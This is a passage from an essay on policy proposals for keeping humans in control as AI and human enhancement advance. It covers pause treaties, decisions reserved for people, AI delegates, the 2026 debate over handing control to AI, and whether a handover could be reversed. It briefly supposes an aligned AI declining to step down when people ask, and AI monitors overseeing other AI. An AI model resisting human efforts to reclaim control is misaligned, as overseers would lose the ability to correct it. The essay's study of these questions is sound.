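Parents and companies can get around rules that stop at a border. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an embryo-editing startup, had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. British clinics may not select embryos for IQ, but The Guardian found a month later that some couples were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking. A government could test children to enforce a ban, but the children have done nothing wrong, and a gene edited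 to match a natural variant may be impossible to tell from an inherited one.

Restricting enhancement while AI advances could in principle weaken human control by holding back the only people able to keep up. Restricting heritable editing would have little effect. If a ten-year moratorium that began in 2025 ended on time, the first children edited after it would start work in the mid-2050s, and AI may outcompete people long before then. Limits on enhancing adults could weaken human control more, because an implant or drug that really improved reasoning would help within months, although none does so yet.

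*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a worldwide pause on AI, ideally lasting decades, during which researchers could work on making AI safe or on raising human intelligence. A ban on heritable editing would block the second kind of work. Anyone who favours both a long pause and a ban must therefore rely on unenhanced researchers to make AI safe, or hope to keep the pause going forever.

### Halting or slowing AI

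Bensinger, Yudkowsky and their co-authors at MIRI want governments to act against AI itself. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it. In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips.

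A fixed limit on computation becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years a training run at the limit could produce an AI that would have needed 1,024 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is harder to monitor than large data centers.

In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 instead of halting it indefinitely. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement modelled on nuclear deterrence that puts each side's AI computers at risk if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we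 currently know of". It could fail if a government ran a secret project or decided it was ahead and no longer needed the deal.

Neither a halt nor letting dozens of companies catch up would stop displacement by itself. An AI can take an accountant's job once it does the work as well for less money, and existing systems would keep getting cheaper during a halt unless the treaty stopped that too. Letting more companies catch up would make it harder for one of them to dominate, but it would also give employers more AI systems to choose from. A halt would mainly give people time to decide what to do about displacement, and it would prevent the extreme case in which AI is so far ahead that people can no longer decide anything.

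If governments won't agree, Alexander's fallback is for the companies that take alignment most seriously to stay ahead of the rest, pause together for as long as their lead lasts, and use that time for safety research. They would then release a superintelligence just before a less careful competitor would. He opposes asking such companies to stop on their own, because the race might continue without them.

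Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback is the same plan as an openly nationalistic race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side quickly build something dangerous to stay ahead of the bad side. The fallback is better than an unrestrained race if the companies are as careful as Alexander hopes and nobody can stop their rivals. But it lets a few executives and researchers decide for everyone else, enhanced or not.

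### Reserving decisions for people and giving them AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues propose steps for a world in which AI remains in wide use. The first is to measure human influence, for instance by tracking how income is split between people and AI systems. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important work.

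Some decisions are already reserved for people. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, which makes it hard for an AI to hold property in its own name. These rules impose little burden so far, because hardly anyone wants an AI to launch nuclear weapons or own property. A rule that only people may approve loans would impose a much larger burden, and banks would have a reason to move the work to a country without that rule.

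A person can also hold a reserved power without exercising it, as the nephew in the imagined town would if he signed decisions he didn't understand. Kulveit and colleagues would require AI systems and their outputs to be understandable to people. This would help, but it would also slow the systems down, so it faces the same competitive pressure as the other measures.

If roles are reserved for humans, enhanced people can still fill them. If the law required a human judge, for example, an enhanced candidate would probably get the job. Such a rule is enough for someone who only wants to keep AI from ruling, but it won't give unenhanced people a say in decisions such as the budget.

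Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent a person's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. A resident's delegate could read an entire budget, find the clause that raises her property tax, and bargain with other residents' delegates over an amendment. This would require no bans, and she could dismiss her delegate whenever she liked.

The delegate's maker might bias it slightly towards the maker's interests, and she would struggle to notice. Her neighbours could also afford better delegates, unless the state supplied everybody with the same model. But even a perfect delegate only gives her negotiating skill. A brilliant lawyer can't get much for a client who has nothing the other side wants, so delegates would work best while she still has property and a vote to bargain with. And if residents accept whatever their delegates negotiate, the town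 will gradually hand its politics over to AI.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (2026) describes several ways people might deliberately transfer control. In the fifth, which he calls "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI were wiser and kinder than any government, detailed instructions from people might only make the result worse.

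In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favouring this version. She doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and she asks what democracy would mean after a handover and when most of humanity would have agreed to one. She also quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that permanent rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. Its ten-year delay and public research would give people more time to object than Alexander's fallback does, but wouldn't by themselves give people a vote.

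AI companies joined the argument on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at rival companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) names Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who had warned against a handover or a loss of human control. Both men work for Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason for some caution about their motives.

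Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the idea of handing human control to AI absurd. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. The Straits Times reports that he also said AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

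Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the statement consistent with everything Amodei had said publicly. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 Anthropic slide, which he doubted the company had fully approved. Lovely (2026) quotes the slide in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* as envisioning a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's essays, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Even if Williams is right about the other leaders, he may be wrong about Amodei, since a chief executive can sincerely reject a view that many employees hold.

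The denial is also narrower than it seems. Amodei rejected surrendering free will, but the original report concerned giving up some decision-making power, which people do whenever they let AI write a program. Lovely objects that replacing human workers with machines is itself incompatible with democracy, because nobody voted for it and most people wouldn't. Democracies have let many inventions destroy jobs without a vote, so the objection also depends on the claim that AI could leave voters unable to reverse the result. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that it could, a company might oppose every deliberate handover of control and still help cause the same loss of control.

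Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, finds an early form of this in ordinary life. At a talk, he saw that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had written the speaker's slides, and he had the same feeling as when he read Alexander's prompt to the godlike AI.

Mowshowitz thinks the only real alternative to handover that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. He thinks most company leaders know that handover is unpopular but have no better plan. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that trustworthy AI systems could keep people in charge by monitoring the others. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. AI monitors could catch many failures, but people would need to judge whether to trust them, and this would be hardest when the systems were most capable.

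### Whether a handover could be reversed

The Roman Republic gave its dictators sweeping powers for up to six months, and for about three centuries the dictators gave up those powers on time. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and the Senate later made Caesar dictator for life. A handover of power to AI could also have a fixed term, but someone would have to be able to enforce it.

Under Alexander's "God" version, the AI would have the final say. A fully aligned AI might well step down if people asked, but it might also conclude that they were making a mistake. Either way, people would be relying on its character. If they could take power back against its wishes, they would still have control in the sense used here, because they could revise society's goals. They would have delegated a great deal to the AI without handing over control completely.

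People would also need the skills to take the work back from AI. Thirty years after AI took over a tax office, an employee who had been 35 would be 65, and nobody younger would have done the job. A government could keep some offices under human management for practice, much as airlines make pilots fly by hand, but it would have to accept worse service every year to maintain skills it might never need.

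Bostrom suggests that people who plan to alter their own minds could first give someone they trust the power to reverse the change if they turn into someone they wouldn't have approved of. A society could give a similar power to an oversight body outside the AI's control, with its own sources of information and its own means of shutting the AI down. Its members might have to be willing to use that power against an AI that most people had come to like.

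### What each proposal would leave unenhanced people

| Proposal | Who would decide | What unenhanced people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and subsidies under a singleton | Whoever runs the singleton | A protected share, if it counts them among those it protects |
| Treaty against heritable changes | Governments, with a world body for exceptions | A veto over one kind of enhancement, while they are the majority |
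| Halt or delay of AI | Mainly the American and Chinese governments | Most of their present influence, while it lasts |
| Decisions and assets reserved for people | National legislatures | A human veto over AI, which enhanced people might exercise for them |
| AI delegates | Each person, within limits the maker sets | A more effective voice, but no guarantee |
| Handover | Whoever controls the AI, and afterwards the AI | Good treatment, if the AI is as good as its makers hope |

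Good treatment might make the woman richer than a veto would, but she could do nothing if that treatment stopped. A protected share would at least leave her with something to bargain with. None of the proposals gives unenhanced people a lasting veto of their own, though a constitution could.

Northern Ireland has tried something similar since 1998. Thirty members of its Assembly can require a measure to win support from both unionists and nationalists, so that neither community can outvote the other. In 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and unionists used the rule to block it. The British Parliament legalised it anyway four years later. Unenhanced people with a veto over everything could obstruct an enhanced majority in the same way, and the majority would have good reason to abolish the veto. The majority would be more likely to keep a veto that covered only a few matters,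 such as taking unenhanced people's property, removing their vote or raising the standard of legal competence.
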